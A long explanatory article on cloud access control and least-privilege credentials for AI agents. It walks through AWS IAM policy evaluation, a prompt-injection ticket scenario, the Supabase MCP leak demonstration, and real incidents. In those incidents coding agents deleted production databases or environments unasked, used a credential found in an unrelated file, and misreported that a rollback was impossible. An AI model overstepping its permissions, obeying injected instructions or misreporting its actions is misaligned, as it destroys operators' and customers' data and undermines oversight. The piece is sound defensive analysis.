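# Least-privilege credentials and cloud roles for AI agents that operate national infrastructure

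## How cloud systems decide who may change what

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which plans and carries out actions with little or no human input between steps. Businesses and governments have begun to let agents operate computing systems, where they may restart servers, change network settings, clear out old storage or move data between databases. To do this, an agent needs a credential, which is secret data that a computer system accepts as evidence of who is making a request. How much the agent can change, on purpose or by mistake, depends on the credential's permissions.

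National infrastructure has no agreed definition, but here the term covers government cloud services and the computer systems behind energy, payments, health care and public benefits. A government cloud is a group of cloud regions or accounts that a provider keeps separate from its commercial ones and that a government has authorised for its own data and systems. Its rules for who may do what are largely the same as those in the commercial regions. Mistakes do more harm, though, because people who depend on a benefits database or a hospital booking system cannot switch to another one.

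Customers control a cloud platform through application programming interface (API) calls, which are structured messages that each request one operation. Some calls only read information. Others change the system's state, such as by deleting a server or opening a firewall port, and engineers call these mutations. The platform's identity and access management (IAM) system determines which identity may perform which operation on which resource. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, documents its version in detail and will serve as the example. Microsoft's and Google's clouds have close equivalents under other names.

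### Users, roles and keys

An IAM user is a permanent identity for a person or program. A person signs in with a password. A program usually holds an access key, made up of a key ID and a secret, and signs its requests with the secret. According to AWS's guide to programmatic access, these long-term keys never expire. They are the most common example of a static credential, which is a key, password or token that stays valid until someone revokes or replaces it. Anyone who copies an access key can use it from anywhere, unless a policy restricts where requests may come from.

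A role, by contrast, is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session, and it has no permanent key. The caller requests the role from the AWS Security Token Service (STS), which returns a key ID, a secret and a token that sets when the credentials expire. According to AWS's *AssumeRole* reference page, a session lasts one hour by default and can be set to last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. Long-term key IDs begin with AKIA and temporary ones with ASIA, which helps anyone searching an agent's files for credentials that should not be there.

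AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends temporary credentials for both people and programs. It also lists cases where long-term keys are still necessary, such as WordPress plugins and some third-party tools that cannot assume a role. A program outside AWS must prove its identity, for instance with a certificate or a signed token from the platform it runs on, before STS will give it temporary credentials.

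A program that may take on a powerful role at any time has a standing permission, one that it holds all the time, whether or not a current task needs it. Short-lived credentials alone do not change this, because the program can request a new session each time the old one expires. Expiry protects against a thief who copies the session's key, but it does much less against a program that is entitled to the role.

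### One request, from credential to decision

Suppose a maintenance program in a benefits agency's AWS account needs to restart a server. The program signs a request with its credential and sends it. AWS's *How IAM works* describes what happens next. IAM matches the credential to a principal, meaning a user, role or other identity that the account trusts. This step, authentication, establishes only who is calling. AWS then assembles the request context, which has five components: the action (restart), the resource (this server), the principal, environment data such as the caller's network address and the time, and data about the resource, such as a tag marking the server as part of the payments system.

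IAM then decides whether to authorise the request by comparing its context with every policy that applies to it. A policy is a document that lists operations to allow or deny. IAM refuses any request that no policy allows.

Several policies can apply to a single request. The role's own policy grants permissions, and the others can only restrict them. A permission boundary, which a security team attaches to the role, limits what the role's policy can grant. The organisation's control policy (a "service control policy" in AWS's terms) limits every identity in an account or a group of accounts. A session policy, which the caller passes when it takes on the role, limits that one session. AWS describes the session's permissions as the intersection of the role's policy and the session policy.

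In simplified form, a request succeeds only if the role's policy, the permission boundary, the organisation's control policy and the session policy all allow it. An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides any permission.

For example, suppose the role's policy allows every server operation and also allows creating new roles, a permission left over from an earlier project. The boundary allows only server operations. The organisation's control policy explicitly denies deleting anything tagged "payments" and allows everything else. The session policy allows the program to restart or delete server A, which is tagged "payments".

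| Request | Role's policy | Permission boundary | Organisation's control policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart server A | allows | allows | allows | allows | succeeds |
| Restart server B | allows | allows | allows | no permission | fails |
| Create a new role | allows | no permission | allows | no permission | fails |
| Delete server A | allows | allows | explicitly denies | allows | fails |

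The attempt to create a role should worry a security team most, because an identity that can create roles can often give itself more permissions. Here the boundary blocks the attempt even if whoever wrote the session policy carelessly allowed it. Someone also mistakenly gave the session permission to delete server A, but the organisation's policy happened to block the deletion.

AWS (2025) lists exceptions to this rule in the draft manual for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of regions. Every identity starts with no access except the account's root user, which is created with the account and has full access by default. A cap applies only if someone has set it up, so a program that takes on a role without passing a session policy gets everything the role's other policies allow. Requests from one account to another need permission in both accounts.

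Resource-based policies, which an administrator attaches to a resource such as a storage bucket and not to an identity, create the exception that someone designing for agents is most likely to miss. The boundary and the session policy still limit access that a bucket's policy grants to a role, but not access it grants to an individual role session. Within a single account, a session named in the bucket's policy can use the bucket even if the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy don't mention it, unless a policy explicitly denies the request. Anyone who relies on a session policy to confine an agent should also check the policies on resources in the same account, or write the most important limits as explicit denials.

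### Least privilege and its four limits

Policies of this sort can express almost any division of power. Security engineers choose among them using the principle of least privilege, under which an identity should hold only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it requires them. The principle dates from the mid-1970s. Its main purpose from the start was to limit damage from accidents and errors, with resistance to deliberate attack as a further benefit, and that order of priorities suits AI agents fairly well.

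In a cloud account, least privilege means limiting each permission by action, resource, time and conditions. A limit on action might let an agent restart a server but do nothing else to it. Such a limit can exclude a lot, because platforms divide operations finely. IAM alone supports more than 40 separate actions on a user account. A limit on resource confines the permission to one server, one table or one folder of a storage bucket.

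Conditions make a permission depend on the circumstances of the request. A policy can require an encrypted connection, or accept a call only when it arrives through a particular service. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. According to AWS's guidance on agent access, the MCP servers it manages attach a marker to every call they pass on. A policy can check for the marker and refuse an agent's deletion while letting an engineer with the same role carry it out. The marker is missing if the agent skips the MCP server and calls AWS from an ordinary command line, as coding agents can.

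The time limit is the easiest to quantify. Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less*, an item in a security checklist for AWS accounts, gives 90 days as the longest a key should stay in use, and AWS's automated check *access-keys-rotated* uses the same default. The shortest session that STS issues lasts 15 minutes, so a key replaced every 90 days is usable 8,640 times as long. The ratio is 2,160 for the default one-hour session and 180 for the 12-hour maximum. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment in its life would have an average of 45 days left to use the key and seven and a half minutes left to use the shortest session.

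These figures make the static key look better than it is, because they hold only if somebody replaces it on schedule. AWS sets no schedule on its current best-practice page. It advises customers to update keys when needed, for example when an employee leaves.

The same ratio is a poor measure of exposure to mistakes. AWS warns that an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds. Even at 100 calls a second, an agent can make 90,000 calls in a 900-second session, enough to delete everything in most accounts. Limits on actions and resources provide nearly all the protection against errors by the legitimate holder. They determine the blast radius, which is everything that one mistaken or hostile use of a credential could damage. If a role can delete any server in an account, its blast radius is the whole account, even if the task concerns a single test machine.

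Few organisations start with tight limits. AWS tells customers that they might begin with broad permissions while they learn what a program needs, and then narrow them. It offers a tool that drafts a policy from the log of what a role has done. This works for a program that does the same thing every night, but less well for an agent, whose next task may require steps it has never taken. Permissions also tend to expand over time. In a list of common failings, AWS describes teams that widen an agent's permissions each time it meets an access-denied error, without asking whether the agent should have been attempting that operation. The list also includes reviewing agents' access only once a year or after an incident, a schedule designed for human staff, although an agent's permissions can drift much faster than a person's.

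### What changes when the caller is an agent

An engineer can read a conventional program's source code, list every API call it contains and grant exactly those. An agent decides on its calls while it runs, so its code shows which tools it has but not which of them it will use or on what. AWS concludes that its customers must assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and should ask how bad the result would be if it acted outside its intended use, which is a more demanding question than what the agent needs for its job.

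The problem gets worse when agents use people's roles. An administrator may have full rights over an organisation's storage because colleagues trust that person to recognise production data and leave it alone. A developer who connects a coding agent to the cloud often gives it those same credentials because they are already on the machine, so the agent gets the administrator's permissions without the administrator's judgement.

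AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* notes that an agent can complete an unintended action before a human can step in. It advises reserving human approval for operations with serious consequences, because reviewers who face a constant stream of requests start approving them by reflex. The permission system is therefore the only safeguard on routine calls.

Agents also read text that outsiders can write, which exposes them to prompt injection, where an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Suppose an electricity company has an agent that works through support tickets and holds a role that can change firewall rules. An outsider submits a ticket reporting that the customer portal is down, and ends it with what looks like a note asking the maintenance team to open a remote-access port to a certain outside address. Because the agent receives the ticket and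 its operator's instructions as one stream of text, it may well open the port.

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis built a working version of the attack against Supabase, a database company. In the set-up described in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025), a developer asks Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor is connected to the database under a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that normally confine each user to particular rows of a table. One ticket contains instructions for the assistant to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker can see (Supabase, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, 2025). The attacker needs no credential, only the ability to file a ticket. The researchers used a test database, and nobody's data leaked.

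Security engineers have known for decades that someone who lacks a permission can induce a program with that permission to use it for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time to many customers on shared machines. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

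Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some of its programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a reference supplied by the user, and no user could supply one for the billing file.

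This solution depends on a program keeping its inputs separate, which language models do not do reliably. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Training a model to prioritise its real instructions, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks. SQL injection, an older attack, hides database commands in text entered into a web form, and programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. The NCSC sees no equivalent defence for language models. The Record reported that the agency expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove, and that organisations must manage it through design and by limiting what they use the systems for. If so, an agent's permissions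 matter more than its ability to detect prompt injection.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

None of the five components of AWS's request context records why the caller wants the operation, who first asked for it, or what else depends on the resource. IAM can therefore establish that a role may delete a database, but not whether the database should be deleted today.

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes an apparently unused database a second, hidden workload relies on. The call is well formed and fully authorised, but it causes an outage. He and Yu, who are making the case for their own system, argue that better reasoning in the model will not solve this, because the agent lacks the information it would need. Their argument is stronger when the agent's role cannot see the second workload. If the agent could have checked the database's recent connections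 but didn't, better reasoning would have helped.

Chains of agents can produce the same kind of error without any agent holding a false belief. In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security chief executive Itamar Apelblat describes a support system made up of several agents. A ticket asks for an urgent password reset on an administrator's account and gives the account number. The first agent extracts the number and passes the job along. The last agent has permission to reset any customer's password because that is its function, so it resets this one. No agent checks whether the sender has any right to the account. Security staff who look at the logs afterwards find a series of permitted operations by trusted identities.

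In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat both prompt injection and failures of this sort as gaps in authorisation. They argue that besides checking that the agent holds a valid credential, a system must establish whose authority the agent is exercising, for which task and within what limits, at each call rather than once at the start. Tighter roles help only in part. A role that can delete only one named database limits the damage, but an agent can still use it to delete that database at the wrong time.

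### How common standing access is

The available figures come from companies that sell products in this area. 1Password, which makes password and credential management software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports the results. Of the developers surveyed, 46% were running agents in production, and 40% gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, which continued after the task ended. About a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. Among all respondents, 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information, and about four in ten organisations had agents that reached data nobody had approved.

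In the same survey, about 47% of developers said they had seen prompt injection, in which an agent takes an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with too many privileges. Non-human identities include conventional service accounts as well as agents, so the 33% doesn't measure agent incidents alone.

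Token Security, which secures AI agents' identities, reports that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots in its research had never been used but still had live credentials. It also found that 51% of the external actions set up for such chatbots relied on hard-coded credentials. Itamar Apelblat, the company's chief executive, attributes the hard-coding to haste and says the people who set up chatbots are often business staff who know only passwords and API keys.

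Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, and 1Password is building a service that issues credentials to agents. Its survey covers private firms and depends on what respondents know and are willing to admit. Neither company's figures cover government clouds, where the rules may be stricter or the systems older. Still, the two companies reached similar results by different methods, and standing access for agents would be common even if the true rates were half those reported.

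Expiry dates alone may not fix this. In the 1Password survey, a senior network administrator at a mid-sized company blamed a major outage in the previous quarter on an agent using an expired credential. Finding the cause took a long time, because the company had almost no audit trail for its non-human accounts.

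## PocketOS, April 2026: an unscoped token deletes a production database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept a long-lived token in one of its files that gave access to its whole account with Railway, the company that hosted its database. On Friday 24 April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent found the token and used it to delete the production database. The agent was Cursor, which was also the assistant in the Supabase demonstration, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

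There are two first-hand accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. Railway responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The accounts agree about the API call and differ mainly over the backups and how far customers could have limited the token.

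### One call from a test environment

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. Crane describes the task as routine until the agent ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service such as a database.

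To delete a volume through Railway's API, a program must send a token that identifies the account it is acting for. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single volumeDelete request with the ID of the volume that held the production database. Neither account of the incident explains how an agent working in staging came to use a production ID.

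Railway's API carried out the request without requiring confirmation. Abdelwahab says the API had always run mutations requested by authenticated callers. Automated deployment scripts rely on that behaviour. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

### The date, the outage and the losses

Crane's post places the deletion on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and elsewhere in the post called 23 April the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database*, Balinov's analysis for the security company Mondoo, gives "Friday, April 25", but that date was a Saturday.

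The length of the outage is less certain. The OECD incident monitor's summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives 30 hours. That figure seems to come from Crane's post, where it refers to how long after the deletion Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Leib (2026) reported in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that the missing data came back on the Sunday. So the full outage probably lasted less than 30 hours, but recent records were missing for about two days.

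At first PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of reservations and new customer sign-ups. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

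Railway says it recovered everything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied there. Most of the delay therefore came before the successful restoration began. PocketOS couldn't start that restoration itself, and Crane now wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they will recover a customer's data.

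### What the token was for and what it could do

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that customers attach to their services, using Railway's command-line tool, but it could also delete any volume in the account. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known. Abdelwahab confirms that it was an account token, the broadest kind, and concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

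Railway's *Public API* guide lists three kinds of token that customers can create. An account token gives access to everything its owner can reach, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one environment, such as staging or production, within one project. For OAuth, a standard way for users to grant outside applications limited access, Railway offers viewer, member and admin levels. But the guide lists no way to restrict an ordinary token to particular operations. Of the four limits that least privilege can set, Railway's tokens offered only the limit on resources.

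Railway customers had already asked about read-only API access. One, mariocodesforfun, learned on the company's forum that a token inherits the access of the user it belongs to. Another later asked for a read-only token specifically for running the command-line tool with AI agents. A careful customer could have created the token under a second user with a weaker role, but that is a lot of work just to manage a few domain names.

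Balinov points out that Railway's tokens can be limited by environment, contrary to another claim in Crane's post. No one could have limited the token to domain operations, but PocketOS could have confined it to staging, which would have kept it from touching production.

A token without production access might not have worked for Crane's task, because custom domains usually belong to live services. If Crane is right that every token could delete volumes, even a project token for production would have allowed this deletion. A narrower scope existed, but none matched the task, contrary to Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed". On AWS, an administrator could have written a policy that allowed only changes to domain records.

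Railway had a similar weakness in its own systems. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, an attacker obtained a credential that Railway intended only for finishing software builds. An internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client's credential, which let the attacker read records of other customers' builds. The attacker combined this flaw with others to decrypt stored settings and secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway then invalidated every user's sessions and tokens. In both cases, the people who created the credential knew what it was for, but the systems that accepted it did not limit it to that purpose.

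### A 48-hour undo

Railway already had a safeguard against mistaken deletions, but only in its web dashboard. A volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, and Railway emailed the customer a link to restore it. Deletions through the API took effect immediately.

Railway's staff knew about the difference between API and dashboard deletion. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer used volumeDelete on the wrong volume while trying to fix a database that had two volumes attached at the same place. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether Railway had any copy of the production data. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The reply doesn't mention the offsite disaster backups that, according to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps for customers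 whether or not they set up their own. The thread later closed automatically, without any report of a recovery.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay. Railway (2026) announced in its changelog on 1 May that a runaway script or an "overeager agent" could no longer wipe data in one request. The company also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups.

The change is easy to make and would have spared PocketOS most of the weekend's disruption. It protects data more than service, though, because an application can still fail while its volume is awaiting deletion, and the data is still lost unless someone notices within two days. The delay also doesn't cover damage inside a volume, such as an agent logging in to the database and deleting a table. For that, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends a continuous log of changes, from which a customer can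 rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. The token also keeps all its other powers under this change.

### Which controls would have worked

The table compares common controls with the facts of the case, taking each one alone.

| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute expiry, credential still usable | no | the same |
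| Token limited to staging | yes | none |
| Token limited to domain operations | yes | none |
| 48-hour reversible delete | no, but PocketOS could have undone it | a short interruption |
| Daily backup outside the account | no | up to a day of records |
| Approval by a person through a separate channel | probably, if that person recognised the volume | none |
| Written rules for the agent | no, PocketOS had them | the same |

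The first row needs a qualification, because Crane had made the token for an earlier job. If it had lasted only 15 minutes, it would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. Expiry is a good defence against forgotten credentials, but it would not have stopped an agent that held a valid credential with the same permissions. The deletion took nine seconds, which is 1% of a 15-minute session.

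Backups would have helped only if they were out of the token's reach. Railway's documentation had listed the caveat that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane compares this to keeping a copy within the same blast radius as the original. Abdelwahab gives a milder account, in which the deletion spread to the backups' records and made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copy Railway used for the recovery. Railway's backup guide now suggests a daily export to a separate storage bucket, but its worked example puts the bucket in the same project, where an account token could presumably delete it too. A copy with another provider, which the guide also allows, would be safer.

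For approval, Crane suggests making the caller type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. An agent can supply a name as easily as an ID, so a message to a person's phone is a stronger check, provided the agent can't read or answer it.

### Whose failure it was

Most people who have explained the incident had something to gain from their explanations. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and had contacted lawyers before posting. Cooper attributed it to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, calls it an access control failure, which security companies sell products to prevent. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

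The agent made a serious error when it deleted storage without being asked and without checking what the storage held. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model with written safety rules, so buying a better model or adding an instruction was not an obvious remedy. Still, it is hard to blame the model alone, because another customer lost a production database through the same call on 13 April. That customer describes a mistake of their own and mentions no agent.

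The token's broad permissions were the main cause of the loss. If the token had covered only domains, the agent's attempted deletion would have failed with an error, as would any other destructive operation. The API's immediate deletion was the second most important cause, because an undo option would have reversed this mistake but not every other use of the token. The backup design determined how severe the loss appeared on Saturday, but it mattered less once Railway found a usable copy. PocketOS also contributed by storing the token where the agent could read it and by having no recent backup of its own elsewhere.

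Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's "confession". Crane had asked the agent why it deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of rules it had broken, including "I violated every principle I was given". A language model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and a demand for an explanation, so the answer is neither a record of what led to the deletion nor evidence of motive. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point, and Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis. The list of broken rules is also questionable, because one rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and doesn't mention calls to a hosting company. The session log is better evidence of what the agent did, and Crane later went through it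 on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

A similar deletion happened in July 2025 at Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own mistakes. Replit's agent already had access to the live data through its normal set-up, so it didn't have to search for a credential. The company responded by separating development databases from production ones, which limits what the agent can reach even if it ignores instructions.

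### Credentials within an agent's reach

PocketOS never gave its agent the token, so reviewing the permissions it meant to grant would not have revealed the danger. The risk extends beyond one coding assistant. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI used stolen credentials to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An organisation has to count every credential an agent can read or obtain as part of that agent's permissions.

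Railway now steers agents towards its MCP server, where a user approves access in a browser and chooses which workspaces or projects to share. This leaves no token file on the machine, and access tokens expire within an hour. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue can hold only while the agent uses the server. If an old account token is still on the disk, the agent can call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did in April. For coding agents that run on a user's own machine, Railway instead recommends its command-line tool, which saves the user's login session on that machine.

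## AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025: an agent works with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, about four months before the PocketOS deletion, AWS Cost Explorer failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China while an engineer was using Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon had launched in July. Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on cloud services. Kiro was already working with the engineer's permissions, so it did not need to search for a credential.

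Amazon posted its review of the outage internally, so the public evidence is what employees told reporters and what the company said in reply. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives an approximate date of 15 December.

### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times first reported the 13-hour interruption on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). These sources said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and other resources that run a service. Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not obtained the second person's approval that such changes normally need.

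Amazon replied the next day, blaming a misconfigured role and saying that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told the news site The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, unless the user changes that setting.

| Point | Employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon | Status |
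|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | a system for exploring AWS costs | Cost Explorer, in one mainland China region | agreed |
| Kiro's involvement | engineers let it make changes | a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" | agreed |
| Permissions | the same as the operator's | broader than expected | compatible |
| Second person's approval | missing | peer review made mandatory afterwards | not denied |
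| Duration | 13 hours | "brief", with no figure | unsettled |
| Who chose to delete the environment | Kiro | no answer | unknown |
| Main cause | an agent left to fix a problem unsupervised | a misconfigured role | disputed |
| Second outage | an earlier one, involving another AI tool | "entirely false" that it affected AWS | disputed |

The best-known detail, that Kiro decided to delete the environment, comes from anonymous employees. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. The detail is probably right, since Amazon strongly disputed other parts of the report but not this one.

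Employees said the second outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon's comments on it are hard to reconcile. Rosner-Uddin quotes the company as saying that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's public statement then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both comments could be true if something broke in an internal system or in a part of Amazon outside AWS, but nobody can conclude much from the outage without knowing what broke.

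### How an agent inherits permissions

A coding agent on a developer's computer usually uses the credentials already there. According to AWS, these may come from a named profile in a settings file or from environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to programs. IAM then evaluates the agent's requests as the engineer's own. Amazon has not described how Kiro was set up in December, but the employees' account fits this pattern.

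The agent inherits the permissions an engineer uses every day and those the engineer needs once a year, such as permission to rebuild a broken environment from scratch. It also inherits any permissions somebody gave the role by mistake. The engineer may never notice these, because people rarely try operations they don't think they are allowed to perform, but an agent looking for a way to fix a fault may try them.

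*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website hosted on AWS. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it erased the live network, services and database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He later wrote that letting the agent make changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

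### An approval rule that IAM did not enforce

Amazon's engineers normally needed a colleague's approval for changes like these. If the employees are right, the changes went through without approval, so the rule must have depended at least partly on people following it. Unless somebody builds the approval into IAM's policies, the same deletion succeeds without it.

Kiro's request for authorisation does not fill this gap, because it goes to the operator rather than to a second person, and the operator can configure which actions need it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention".

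An unwritten rule works fairly well for people, because an engineer about to delete something knows that colleagues expect to be asked and has a moment to remember it. An agent can't follow the custom unless someone includes it in its instructions, and PocketOS's agent broke even written rules. To make the approval binding, Amazon could move the power to delete live environments from engineers' everyday roles to another role, which they could take on only after a colleague had approved the request in a separate system. Without that approval, an engineer or agent would get an access-denied error.

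Amazon may have done something like this. It says it added "numerous safeguards", but it has named only mandatory peer review for production access and, according to Rosner-Uddin, staff training. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A colleague who approves an engineer's access to production for an afternoon has also not approved each change made that afternoon, so an agent working under that access could still delete the environment.

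Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the health care technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

### Amazon's argument and the reply to it

Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. This is correct as far as permissions are concerned, because IAM evaluates a deletion request the same way whether a person typed it, a script generated it or an agent chose it.

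AWS had a similar accident in 2017 that involved no AI. An employee who meant to take a few servers offline entered a command incorrectly and removed far more, which disrupted S3, the company's main storage service (Axios, 2017). AWS changed the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and refused to take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. That limit stops a wrong command no matter who enters it. Replacing the employee, or the model in the Kiro case, would have left the next user free to make the same mistake.

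The use of an AI tool during an outage is also weak evidence that the tool caused it. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so AI tools will be in use during many outages they did not cause. A bug in AWS's automation software caused its worst outage of that autumn, which lasted 15 hours in October and took down services including Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

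Amazon's argument covers only what the role made possible. It leaves out how likely someone was to use the permission, which changes when an agent has the role. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It has not published figures, but suppose it is right and one change in 100,000 causes a disaster, whoever makes it. An engineer who makes ten changes a day would cause a disaster about once in 40 years of work, while an agent that makes 1,000 a day would cause one about every 100 days. These rates are invented, but at any given error rate, the number of accidents rises with the number of actions.

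An agent may also choose different actions from an engineer with the same permissions. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to repair a test system, but most engineers would hesitate to do it to a service that customers were using. AWS says that people pause or escalate when something seems unusual, and that agents might not recognise ambiguities that are evident to a person. An agent could therefore, in its first week, use a dangerous permission that a human operator had left unused for years.

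Amazon has since used a similar defence for its shopping site. After several outages in March 2026, it said that only one had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Nolan notes that an internal document at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that CNBC reported the reference had disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. This casts some doubt on how freely Amazon acknowledges AI's part in outages, though it concerns different outages from the Cost Explorer one.

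Even if Amazon had corrected the misconfigured role, it would have been too broad for Kiro, because engineers who run a live service need some destructive permissions, and an agent acts more often than they do and hesitates less. A separate, narrower identity for the agent protects against both a misconfigured engineer's role and poor judgement by the agent, so the case for it doesn't depend on which was to blame.

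AWS now gives its customers much the same advice. Its guidance assigns the lowest maturity level to organisations where agents and people share roles. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* quotes Garman, who wrote on 23 November 2026 that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and in many cases far fewer.

The second half of Garman's rule is the important one, because an agent with exactly its operator's permissions satisfies the first half. Kiro had such permissions, according to the employees. The same problem could affect AWS IAM for Agents, which Garman announced in early December. The service will give each agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* quotes AWS's aim of giving an agent "no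 more access than the person it's working for", and warns that an agent under a broad role keeps that role's access whatever its identity is called.

### Limiting the agent to the overlap of two roles

It is safer to give the agent its own role and let it do only what both that role and the requester's role allow. WorkOS, which sells login and permission software, describes this as applying two bounds at once. The agent's role keeps it from inheriting all of an engineer's permissions, while the requester's role prevents the confused deputy problem, in which a junior employee uses the agent to do things the employee isn't permitted to do.

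Suppose a benefits agency has a maintenance agent for its claims service. Both an engineer and an analyst can give it tasks.

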